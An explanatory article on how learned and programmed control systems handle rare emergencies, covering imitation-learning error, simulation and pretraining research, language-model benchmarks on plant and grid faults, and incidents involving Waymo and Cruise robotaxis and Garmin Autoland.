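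When machines control equipment, however, errors can grow much faster than the square of the number of steps. Actions such as setting a motor's speed are continuous, unlike choosing a move in a board game. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, in the worst case, errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the machine settles down by itself after a disturbance. In a simulation they designed to be difficult, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can prevent exponential growth. For a crane, that would mean recording drivers in awkward situations as well as smooth ones.

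It is less clear how much compounding error matters in practice. Robots that learn by imitation often do better when they carry out several planned actions before looking again, and many researchers had attributed this to compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that compounding error played a part, but that missing information mattered much more in its experiments. People act on memory and other information that a model doesn't have if it uses only the latest one or two camera frames. For example, if a crane driver slows down because of a noise ten seconds earlier, the recording shows someone slowing down for no visible reason.

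### Several faults at once

Combinations of faults greatly increase the number of situations a model would have to learn. In an invented example, a terminal makes 200,000 crane lifts a year, and each of 50 possible faults occurs independently in one lift out of 10,000. Each fault occurs about 20 times a year, which soon provides a reasonable number of examples. But there are 1,225 possible pairs of faults. The terminal would have two or three double faults a year, while any particular pair would occur only about once in 500 years. Nearly every double fault would therefore be a pair the terminal had never recorded.

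Real faults are often not independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several machines or safeguards fail at the same time, as when a single flock of geese disabled both engines of flight 1549. A storm could cut a crane's power, cover its cameras with spray and push it along its rails. Such combinations are more likely than the invented example suggests, but a model trained on records from calmer days may have had no examples of them to learn from.

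### Confident errors

An unfamiliar situation does not necessarily make a model less certain. A model that checks whether the area under a load is clear might calculate a score s from the camera image and convert it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives an 88% probability that the area is clear, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. The formula does not measure how similar the image is to the training images, so thick smoke could hide the shapes that the model uses to find people and still produce a very high score. The model also has no output for "can't tell", because it divides all of the probability between "clear" and "not clear".

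Engineers can check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but this check also measures an average. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to its answer for each of a million images and gets 990,000 of them right (these numbers are also invented). Its confidence is accurate overall, even if the only smoky image is among the 10,000 mistakes. When a fire breaks out, smoky images become common, which is a distribution shift. The model could then be wrong about nearly all of them while still giving 99% confidence, and a programmed controller would move the container as if the quay were clear. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar images, but that check can fail as well.

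### Emergencies made of familiar parts

Many emergencies share parts with ordinary situations, so a system does not need to have encountered every one. Sullenberger had years of practice at judging distances and controlling an aircraft's speed before he had to land on a river. A model that has learned to find people in clear weather and containers in fog might also find a person in fog. If a system can handle each of the 50 faults above separately, and the faults don't affect one another, it may also handle all 1,225 pairs. Some of the 300 kinds of event that occurred only once in the invented log may be new combinations of things the system has encountered hundreds of times.

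Liu and Feng include this idea among their possible solutions, noting that people usually learn to drive in less than 100 hours. They suggest that future systems could combine what they learn from data with expectations about how the world works, such as the laws of physics. In 2022 they considered this an open problem for safety-critical systems.

Casner's experiment with surprised pilots showed that knowing the parts of a rare event is not always enough to handle it, even for people. The parts can also affect one another, as in the 2013 crane incident, when restoring the hydraulic pressure also released the brakes.

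## Can simulation or general knowledge replace missing experience?

Simulation can give a system experience that its records lack. Engineers who have read about the 2013 crane incident can recreate it in a simulator, where a learned system can restore the hydraulic pressure thousands of times without dropping a real container. Another approach is to start with a model already trained on an enormous range of text, images or video, in the hope that it has learned enough about fires, brakes and people to cope with an emergency that no terminal has recorded.

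### Choosing what to simulate

In the simplest kind of simulated emergency, an engineer scripts the fault. For example, the power fails ten seconds into a lift, and the simulator calculates how the load moves and what the sensors would read. A system trained only on this case may learn to rely on that timing, so engineers also randomise conditions such as the timing, wind, container weight and brake friction. Randomising also helps when nobody knows the real value of a condition, such as how well a worn brake grips. Engineers can train the system on the whole plausible range and hope that the real value lies inside it.

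Most simulated runs under random conditions are easy, so engineers can have a program search for difficult ones. For example, a crane controller might let the load hit something in one random run out of 10,000 (an invented figure). The program starts with the runs that came closest to a collision, changes the wind or timing slightly, keeps the changes that bring the load closer, and repeats until the controller fails. The engineers then add the failure to the training set. Testers use similar searches to estimate how often a system would fail in service, but they must account for the fact that the search produces failures far more often than they would occur in service.

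All of these methods depend on objects and weather that somebody has built into the simulator. A world model, which learns from data to predict how a scene will develop, can generate new ones. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce laser distance readings as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road users, or change what a car did in a recorded drive and generate what might have followed. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. Waymo's cars may never have encountered any of these, but videos of tornadoes and elephants are easy to find. The announcement gives no measurements of how much simulated practice improves the cars' driving.

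### One round of training

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, measured the effect of a much simpler kind of artificial emergency. They worked with ReCogDrive, a model that takes an image from a car's front camera and plans the next few seconds of driving. It had learned from recordings of ordinary drives, and it hardly reacted when a person appeared in its path. One round of additional training went like this:

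1. The researchers picked 1,957 moments from recordings of ordinary driving.
2. They drew a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into the images, at a point that the real car had reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. This gave them 11,742 dangerous scenes.
3. They calculated how the car should have braked, because no recording could show a driver reacting to a pedestrian who wasn't there.
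4. They trained the model to produce these braking plans. A third of the examples were dangerous scenes, a third had the same objects outside the car's path, and a third were unedited.
5. They tested the updated model on edited scenes from separate recordings.

Without the harmless objects, the model might have learned to brake at any trace of image editing. For the dangerous scenes, the researchers used a constant deceleration:

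deceleration = v² / 2s, up to a limit of 8 m/s²

Here v is the car's speed and s is the distance to a point one metre short of the obstacle. In an invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead. The car has to brake at 3.6 m/s², which is well within the limit. If the pedestrian is only 5 metres ahead, the car would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², which is more than a car can usually manage on a dry road. Braking at the limit, the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. The researchers kept cases like the second in the training set so that the model would learn to slow down as much as possible.

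The researchers had to calculate the braking plans because a model that never brakes hard cannot discover by trial and error that braking hard works. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a higher score, called a reward. The researchers let ReCogDrive make 32 attempts at each of 300 dangerous scenes. In about three-quarters of the scenes, all the attempts earned the same reward, so training could not favor any of them over the others. Training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

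The calculated plans worked much better. Theodoridis and colleagues counted a plan as safe if it kept the car on the road and avoided any collision for which the car would be at fault. Showing the model the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by only 0.5 percentage points before the extra training, but by 41.4 points afterwards. The model's score for ordinary driving barely fell, from 86.2 to 86.0. On unedited scenes, only 0.9% of the new plans covered at least 20% less distance than the old ones, so the model had not simply learned to brake all the time.

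### From edited images to real ones

A model that brakes for drawn pedestrians might still ignore real obstacles. To test this, the researchers took 308 unedited images in which a nearly stationary vehicle was 5 to 15 metres ahead, and gave the model a false speed that put the car on course to hit that vehicle. The original model made a safe plan in 6.8% of these tests and the retrained one in 54.2%. The retrained model also reacted to animals, although its extra training had included none. When the researchers drew animals into the car's path, seeing the animals raised the retrained model's share of safe plans by 28.1 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the original model.

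The improvement on real images is large, but nearly half of the plans were still unsafe, and no car drove any of them. Each test scored a single plan, whereas a real car replans continually and might brake late or change its plan. The experiment therefore supports transfer from edited images to real images, but is weaker evidence of transfer to a moving car.

### Practising a reactor emergency

Reinforcement learning is more useful when partly right actions can earn a partial reward. Seoung, Bae and Lee (2025), in *Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control*, used it to train a system on an emergency procedure for nuclear reactors. Operators may need this procedure if a reactor has a small leak and the high-pressure pumps that should replace the lost water fail. They release steam to cool the reactor and lower its pressure until other pumps can add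 water. They must cool it quickly, but by no more than 55.6 °C per hour, because faster cooling could damage the reactor vessel.

The system controlled the valves in a simulator. When a run missed the target cooling rate, the training program could relabel the rate it did reach as the goal, so that failed runs still provided useful examples. The results depended heavily on the reward. In one version, the reward increased as the cooling rate approached 55.6 °C per hour from above or below, and the overshoot ratio (probably the share of time steps above the limit) was 61.54%. When the researchers gave no reward above the limit, the ratio fell to 10.91%. A steeper reward near the limit roughly halved the average squared error but raised the ratio to 17.49%. Even the version with the lowest ratio repeatedly exceeded the limit, which the procedure requires operators to respect. The researchers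 did not test how often human operators would exceed it.

They also added noise to one signal, the flow of water to the steam generators, which increased the error by only 1.4 to 2.3%. That is encouraging, but a real plant has noise in many signals at once, and some instruments may give completely misleading readings, as at Three Mile Island. A 2023 paper on reactor control, *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant*, had reported that its system could also handle cooldown "with substantial success" without being trained for it. Generalising to another task is useful, but it is easier when the simulated physics stay the same.

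### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator includes only the physics and behaviour that its makers put in or that its data contained. To recreate the 2013 crane incident, engineers would have to model how restoring the hydraulic pressure released the brake. If they left this out, a system trained in the simulator could learn that the restart was safe, and more practice would reinforce the error.

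Infrastructure simulators vary greatly in how much they model. Mussi and colleagues describe three for training learned systems: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), Grid2Op models power flows, the heat limits of lines, constraints on generators and random changes in demand. A system can learn a lot about overloads from these features, but they would not prepare it for smoke in a substation. At the simpler end, *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) uses a small nuclear plant built with Pygame, a programming library for video games. The plant has a reactor core, pumps, a steam generator, a turbine and a few other parts. An agent that does well there has shown that it can choose sensible steps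 in a simplified plant, but not that it can run a real one.

People are harder to simulate than pumps. Liu and Feng point out that errors in modelling how road users behave create a gap between simulation and reality. Engineers can model that behaviour from recordings, but dangerous behaviour is rare in those too. A port could have millions of images of workers walking safely past cranes and almost none of a worker running from a fire. Workers simulated from those images would behave much too calmly in a fire.

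World models can fill some of these gaps using videos from elsewhere, but even a realistic video of a flood, for example, doesn't show how much grip a tyre has under the water. Engineers would have to measure or calculate that. If the simulated car grips the road too well, the learned system may practise driving through water that would sweep a real car away.

### Models that learned from almost everything

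Broad pretraining means training a model on a huge and varied collection of text, images or video before adapting it to a particular job. All six driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, including ReCogDrive, started this way. Developers hope that such a model will recognise a cow on a motorway because its training data included cows in other places.

None of the six models handled the edited scenes well without extra training. The inserted objects were easy to see, and an ordinary object detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. Yet when the researchers inserted a crossing pedestrian, about a third of the plans from the AutoVLA model changed by less than 5 centimetres on average. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 when it had two seconds' warning of a standing pedestrian, and 62% of its plans still ended in a collision.

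The researchers did not test human drivers. With half a second's warning, a person would hardly have time to reach the brake pedal. But at 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, a driver with two seconds' warning who took one second to react would have about 11 metres left and could stop in about 8.

Before planning a path, the two Alpamayo models generate a short explanation of what the car should do. When a pedestrian was in the way, the explanation usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing down or stopping, but most of the planned paths did not slow the car enough to avoid a collision. Even an instruction to stop immediately did not prevent most of the collisions. When a stationary car was in the way, the problem started in the explanation itself. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, perhaps because most of the vehicles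 ahead in their training data were moving.

Further training on ordinary driving may also weaken what a model gained from pretraining. Across three stages of ReCogDrive's original training, its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8. Over the same stages, seeing a stationary car made less difference to the share of plans that were safe. At speeds below 20 km/h, the improvement fell from 10.39 to 3.29 percentage points. The first two stages also used different components to produce the path, so the training data may not explain the whole decline. But we would expect a decline if ordinary examples outweighed rare ones in training.

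Other tests require less sudden reactions. In a simulated driving test with animal crossings and fully blocked roads, *BLUE* (2026) reports success rates of 55% for an existing language-based model, SimLingo, and 59% for an improved version. A programmed planner succeeded in 95.3% of cases, but the comparison is unfair because the simulator gave it information that the learned models had to work out from camera images. Its result does show that most of the situations could be handled.

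### Knowing a procedure and using it

Language models may contain a great deal of technical knowledge from manuals and textbooks. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, 14 past papers from a US exam for reactor operators, which had a pass mark of 80%. The model answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. It passed 8 of the 14 after the researchers trained it on 3,577 other exam questions with explanations and let it look up passages in handbooks.

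The researchers chose a model that could run on a single workstation because nuclear operators often cannot send plant documents to outside companies. Larger models may do better on the exam, but it consists of multiple-choice questions on general engineering and excludes emergency procedures. Human candidates must also pass an operating test. Someone who can recite every procedure may still fail to recognise in time that one applies, as happened at Three Mile Island.

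Simulated plants provide a better test, because a model has to work out what is wrong and act before the plant shuts down. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested four small language models on 20 emergencies, each with one to three faults, in a simulated chemical plant. The models received alarms and measurements, then proposed actions such as starting a standby pump. In 18 of the emergencies, if nobody intervened, the protective system would stop the plant between about seven minutes and three hours after the first fault.

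Several other experiments put language models in charge of simulated faults. *From Detection to Action* (2026) tested two models on process equipment, including a reactor whose cooling gradually deteriorated. *Grid-Agent* (2025) and *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) tested language models on power grids in which some equipment was outside its limits. Their success rates look comparable until one checks what counted as success:

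| Experiment | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz | 12 to 15 of 20 emergencies for three of the four models, with checks on their actions | The plant kept running |
| *From Detection to Action* | 28 of 30 runs for one model and 23 of 30 for the other | The model's action passed a check within a limited number of attempts |
| *Grid-Agent* | 100% for four of six models | The model resolved the grid's violations |
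| *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* | 17 of 39 cases | No violations remained when a program recalculated the grid |

In the chemical plant, only 2 of the 20 emergencies would have ended without a stop if nobody had intervened, so the models helped considerably. But a trained operator would probably have prevented some of the stops too, and the comparison with an unattended plant does not show whether the models would have done better than an operator. In four emergencies, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have kept the plant running. The best models therefore came close to the limit of what one action could achieve. Some of the checks tried out each action in a perfect copy of the simulated plant, which nobody would have for a real plant.

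The results got worse as the grids grew. The model in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* repaired 8 of 13 cases on a grid with 14 connection points, 6 of 13 with 30 and 3 of 13 with 57. On the larger grids, it often reached its step limit. National grids have thousands of connection points. *Grid-Agent*'s perfect scores came from different cases, so they do not contradict these results.

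*RestoreBench* (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a larger grid with 118 connection points. It used 46 cases in which a standard power-flow calculation had failed to find a solution. Plain chatbots generally did worst, and agent-based set-ups did better. Being able to try a change and check the result probably matters as much as a model's existing knowledge of grids.

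There is less evidence for nuclear emergencies. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, connected a language model to a nuclear simulator and gave it a limited choice of actions based on the current step of a procedure. Their prototype rejects actions that the simulator cannot carry out, but does not yet fully check whether an action suits that step. They aimed to record the model's decisions and did not measure how well it operated the plant.

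The speed a model needs depends on the machine. A language model that takes a minute to read alarms and propose an action may be quick enough for a plant that will run for seven more minutes, but it would be too slow for a car two seconds from hitting a pedestrian. Power grids can also require quick decisions, which is why *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) measures its learned grid controller's decision time in milliseconds, as well as how long the simulated grid keeps operating.

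### Where each kind of experience helps

Simulation and general knowledge help with different parts of an emergency. General knowledge from broad pretraining seems most useful for noticing and identifying a problem, especially one nobody has thought to simulate. Simulation is better for teaching a system to carry out a response, because the system can practise with the same controls and limits it will have in operation.

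ReCogDrive's retraining illustrates how simulation and general knowledge can work together. Theodoridis and colleagues left the pretrained part of the model unchanged and adjusted only the part that produces the car's path. After a few hundred updates, that part had learned to act on whether the road ahead was blocked, so the pretrained part must already have contained useful information about this.

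General models can also help engineers find rare events that they have already recorded but overlooked. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to search driving recordings for unusual events and score their value from 1 to 10. An unusual object counts only if it made the car behave differently, for example by braking or changing lanes. A port could search its camera recordings the same way for unreported near misses.

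The fourth task, acting sensibly when no procedure fits, is harder to provide for. A language model can suggest actions that nobody wrote down in advance, and a simulator can test those suggestions if it models the right physics. But a system needs both the language model and the simulator in the emergencies that its developers understand least.

### More practice than any career

Supporters of simulation can point to more practice than any person could get. According to Waymo, its system has driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions of miles in virtual worlds. If a professional driver covered 50,000 miles a year for 40 years (invented but generous numbers), each billion virtual miles would equal 500 careers. Engineers can also fill the virtual miles with emergencies.

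Critics can reply that unforeseen emergencies are missing from the simulator too. If its makers never thought of a failure and their data contain no trace of it, another billion simulated miles will not add it. Randomisation can combine known faults in new ways, and a world model can generate scenes that no engineer would have scripted, but engineers cannot rely on either to produce a hidden connection between a crane's hydraulics and its brakes.

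Theodoridis and colleagues offer a partial solution. They argue that a car might meet endless situations but needs far fewer responses, such as emergency braking. Developers could therefore teach the responses thoroughly and rely on general knowledge to recognise when to use them. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants work similarly. The approach suits cars well because slowing down helps with most obstacles, but it suits cranes less well because stopping is not always the safe response.

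Simulators used to train people also have gaps. In US Airways' exercise for a double engine failure, one engine always restarted. A learned system trained only on that exercise could have repeated it a million times without ever having to land on a river. Sullenberger had not practised a river landing either, but he could draw on years of flying outside the simulator.

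## What happened when deployed systems met unusual conditions?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis were driving in the area. Waymo had prepared them to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where every driver stops and the cars take turns to cross. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some stood waiting in the road, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

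### The San Francisco blackout

At some dark signals, a Waymo car sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then waits for the answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, too many cars needed answers from the same staff.

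Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's fire department and emergency dispatchers. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars keep carrying passengers |
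| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts bringing some cars back because its own facilities have lost power, and dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
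| 17:32 | Fire crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of them. A dispatcher is still on hold 21 minutes later |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and tries to park its cars or return them to the depot |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports to the city reach their peak |

The reports peaked after the suspension because the cars were still on the streets. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable problems in the first few hours, but the firefighters at the substation had a different experience. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told a hearing in March that the trouble began "almost immediately".

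Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the commission's rules. Some cars must have stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported the stops as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders had to move cars.

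Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Waymo points out that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each stop. The total is also a poor guide to how long the stops lasted. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

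The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more emergency calls than usual, had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that these records are incomplete because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

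The cars did fairly well at the first three of the four tasks. They detected the dark signals, had a suitable procedure and usually carried it out. The main weakness was Waymo's arrangement for uncertain cases. A single outage made many cars request help from the same remote staff at once, which made this a common-cause failure. One car on its own, with the same software, would probably have received a prompt answer and continued driving.

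Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", Smart Cities Dive reports. The record supports him at least on the hotline, which dispatchers had already called five times during another emergency in June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Both changes should help in the next blackout, but San Francisco's next big traffic jam had a different cause.

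### Crowds and floods

On the evening of 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in San Francisco for the fireworks. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie, who complained that Waymo's cars struggled as the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians grew. He wrote that by the end of the show they "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the Super Bowl and World Cup games. Traffic was already heavy that night, and neither side gave a count of the stopped cars, so it is hard to say how much of the jam Waymo's cars caused.

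Floods caused trouble several times in 2026. In February, Waymo presented a flooded street as one of the scenes its world model could generate. On 20 April, one of its empty cars reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Alpamayo driving models made a similar mistake with pedestrians.

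Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It owns them all and can change their software and operating limits itself, so the cars did not have to go back to a workshop. While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain by keeping cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May, it also suspended service in several southern cities.

Despite these limits, some cars still drove into floodwater. On 18 November, central San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Waymo had been monitoring the storm for hours and had reduced its fleet, but it did not pause the service until after 11 am. By the mayor's count, at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger said remote staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move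 her car to the right-hand lane.

Waymo acted earlier the next time, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November, before the expected storms (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). It also parked its robotaxis in Los Angeles on 1 December.

Pausing early is a sensible way to keep cars out of floods, but it reduces availability, the share of time a system can do its job. People may need transport most during an emergency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026), Uber, whose drivers are mostly human, was offering free rides to and from shelters while Waymo's cars were parked. However, DoorDash, a delivery company whose couriers are mostly people, also suspended work in parts of the city.

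### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have had repeated trouble with roadworks, which are much more common than floods. In April 2026, six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition of cones would not fix the second problem, which would be a mistake in weighing one danger against another.

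Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The problem returned within months. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice reporting at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

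California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried to get past highway patrol cars the next day, while officers were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban was still in force on 23 November.

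On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a collision at a junction, where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

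Drivers must not pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 after its cars had illegally passed school buses. The regulator is now investigating whether that fix failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it.

A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain all this, since freeway roadworks and school buses are common. Each fix may have covered the situations in the earlier incidents but not enough variations of them. Casner's pilots had a comparable problem when familiar emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. But without knowing how the October incidents differed from those in May, an outsider can't tell whether the fix was too narrow or didn't work at all.

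### Safer on average

San Francisco's mayor's office now thinks robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, according to a Fast Company investigation summarised by GSMinfo. Waymo's crash figures support the first part of that view. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. For San Francisco alone, Waymo claims 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

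To compare driverless cars with human drivers, analysts count the crashes per million miles that the cars drive with nobody at the wheel, then estimate the rate for people who drive on similar roads. The human rate is hard to estimate because people don't report many of their minor crashes, and analysts have to work out roughly how many are missing. Potter does not give the mileage or the exact method behind Waymo's percentages.

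The figures are also the company's own. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes an analysis of federal data showing that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The decline is encouraging, but the analysis does not compare the cars with human drivers. The newspaper also reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road.

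Waymo's pauses could also bias the comparison. If its cars stay parked during a storm while people keep driving, only the human rate includes crashes in that storm. Analysts can correct for this by comparing days when both were driving. The effect is probably small because bad storms are rare, and it could hardly explain an 82% gap.

For the same reason, bad performance in a storm hardly affects the average. If p is the share of miles driven in rare conditions, then:

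average crash rate = (1 − p) × rate in ordinary conditions + p × rate in rare conditions

In an invented example, people have 4 injury crashes per million miles on normal roads and 8 on flooded ones. A robotaxi fleet has 0.7 on normal roads and 80 on flooded ones. If one mile in 1,000 is flooded, people average about 4.0 crashes per million miles and the fleet about 0.78. The fleet has about 80% fewer crashes per mile overall, but ten times as many on flooded roads. On a day when one mile in ten is flooded, the fleet's rate rises to 8.6, compared with 4.4 for people.

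Injury statistics also leave out harm that doesn't come from a crash, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay in the blackout, even if the patient got worse while waiting. They omit the blocked buses and the time dispatchers spent on hold. People's mistakes, such as a confused driver holding up one junction at a dark signal, are usually more scattered than a fleet's, because hundreds of cars with the same software can hesitate in the same hour.

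In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, accepts that the data show driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, but adds that "many times, it can't understand context". Koopman welcomed the freeway ban in the same report. The crash figures and the ban are compatible, because a passenger may be safer in a Waymo on an ordinary day and the city may still want the cars off its streets after an earthquake.

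### When moving was the mistake

Waymo's stationary cars caused trouble during the blackout. Two years earlier, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had badly injured someone by moving when it should have stayed where it was.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

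Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But Cruise's system wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car and did not recognise that a person was underneath, so it carried out the wrong procedure. In terms of the four tasks, it detected the collision, failed at the second task and then did the third fairly well. A human driver might not have avoided the first impact either, but most drivers who had just run someone over would have got out to look before moving the car.

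California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The two cases call for conflicting rules. A rule to stay put after any collision would have prevented the woman in 2023 from being dragged, but across a large fleet it could leave many cars in the way of ambulances. A rule to clear the road quickly could cause a car to drag someone trapped under it. The system therefore has to identify which situation it is in, and it does this least reliably when the situation is unusual.

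### An automatic landing in Colorado

On the day of the San Francisco blackout, a programmed system handled an emergency in the air. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland that can land certain small aircraft if the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It then works through a fixed procedure:

1. It chooses an airport, taking into account the weather, terrain, fuel and length of the runway.
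2. It announces the emergency by radio and flies to the airport.
3. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

The aircraft, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air, had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots were able to fly the aircraft but chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Garmin described the landing as the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency.

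Autoland's radio message wrongly announced that the pilot was incapacitated. The error did not affect the landing, because the procedure is the same whatever is wrong with the pilot. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants have the same advantage. Autoland also had working instruments, an accurate map of runways and terrain, and air traffic controllers who could keep other aircraft out of its way, all of which a robotaxi in a blackout lacks.

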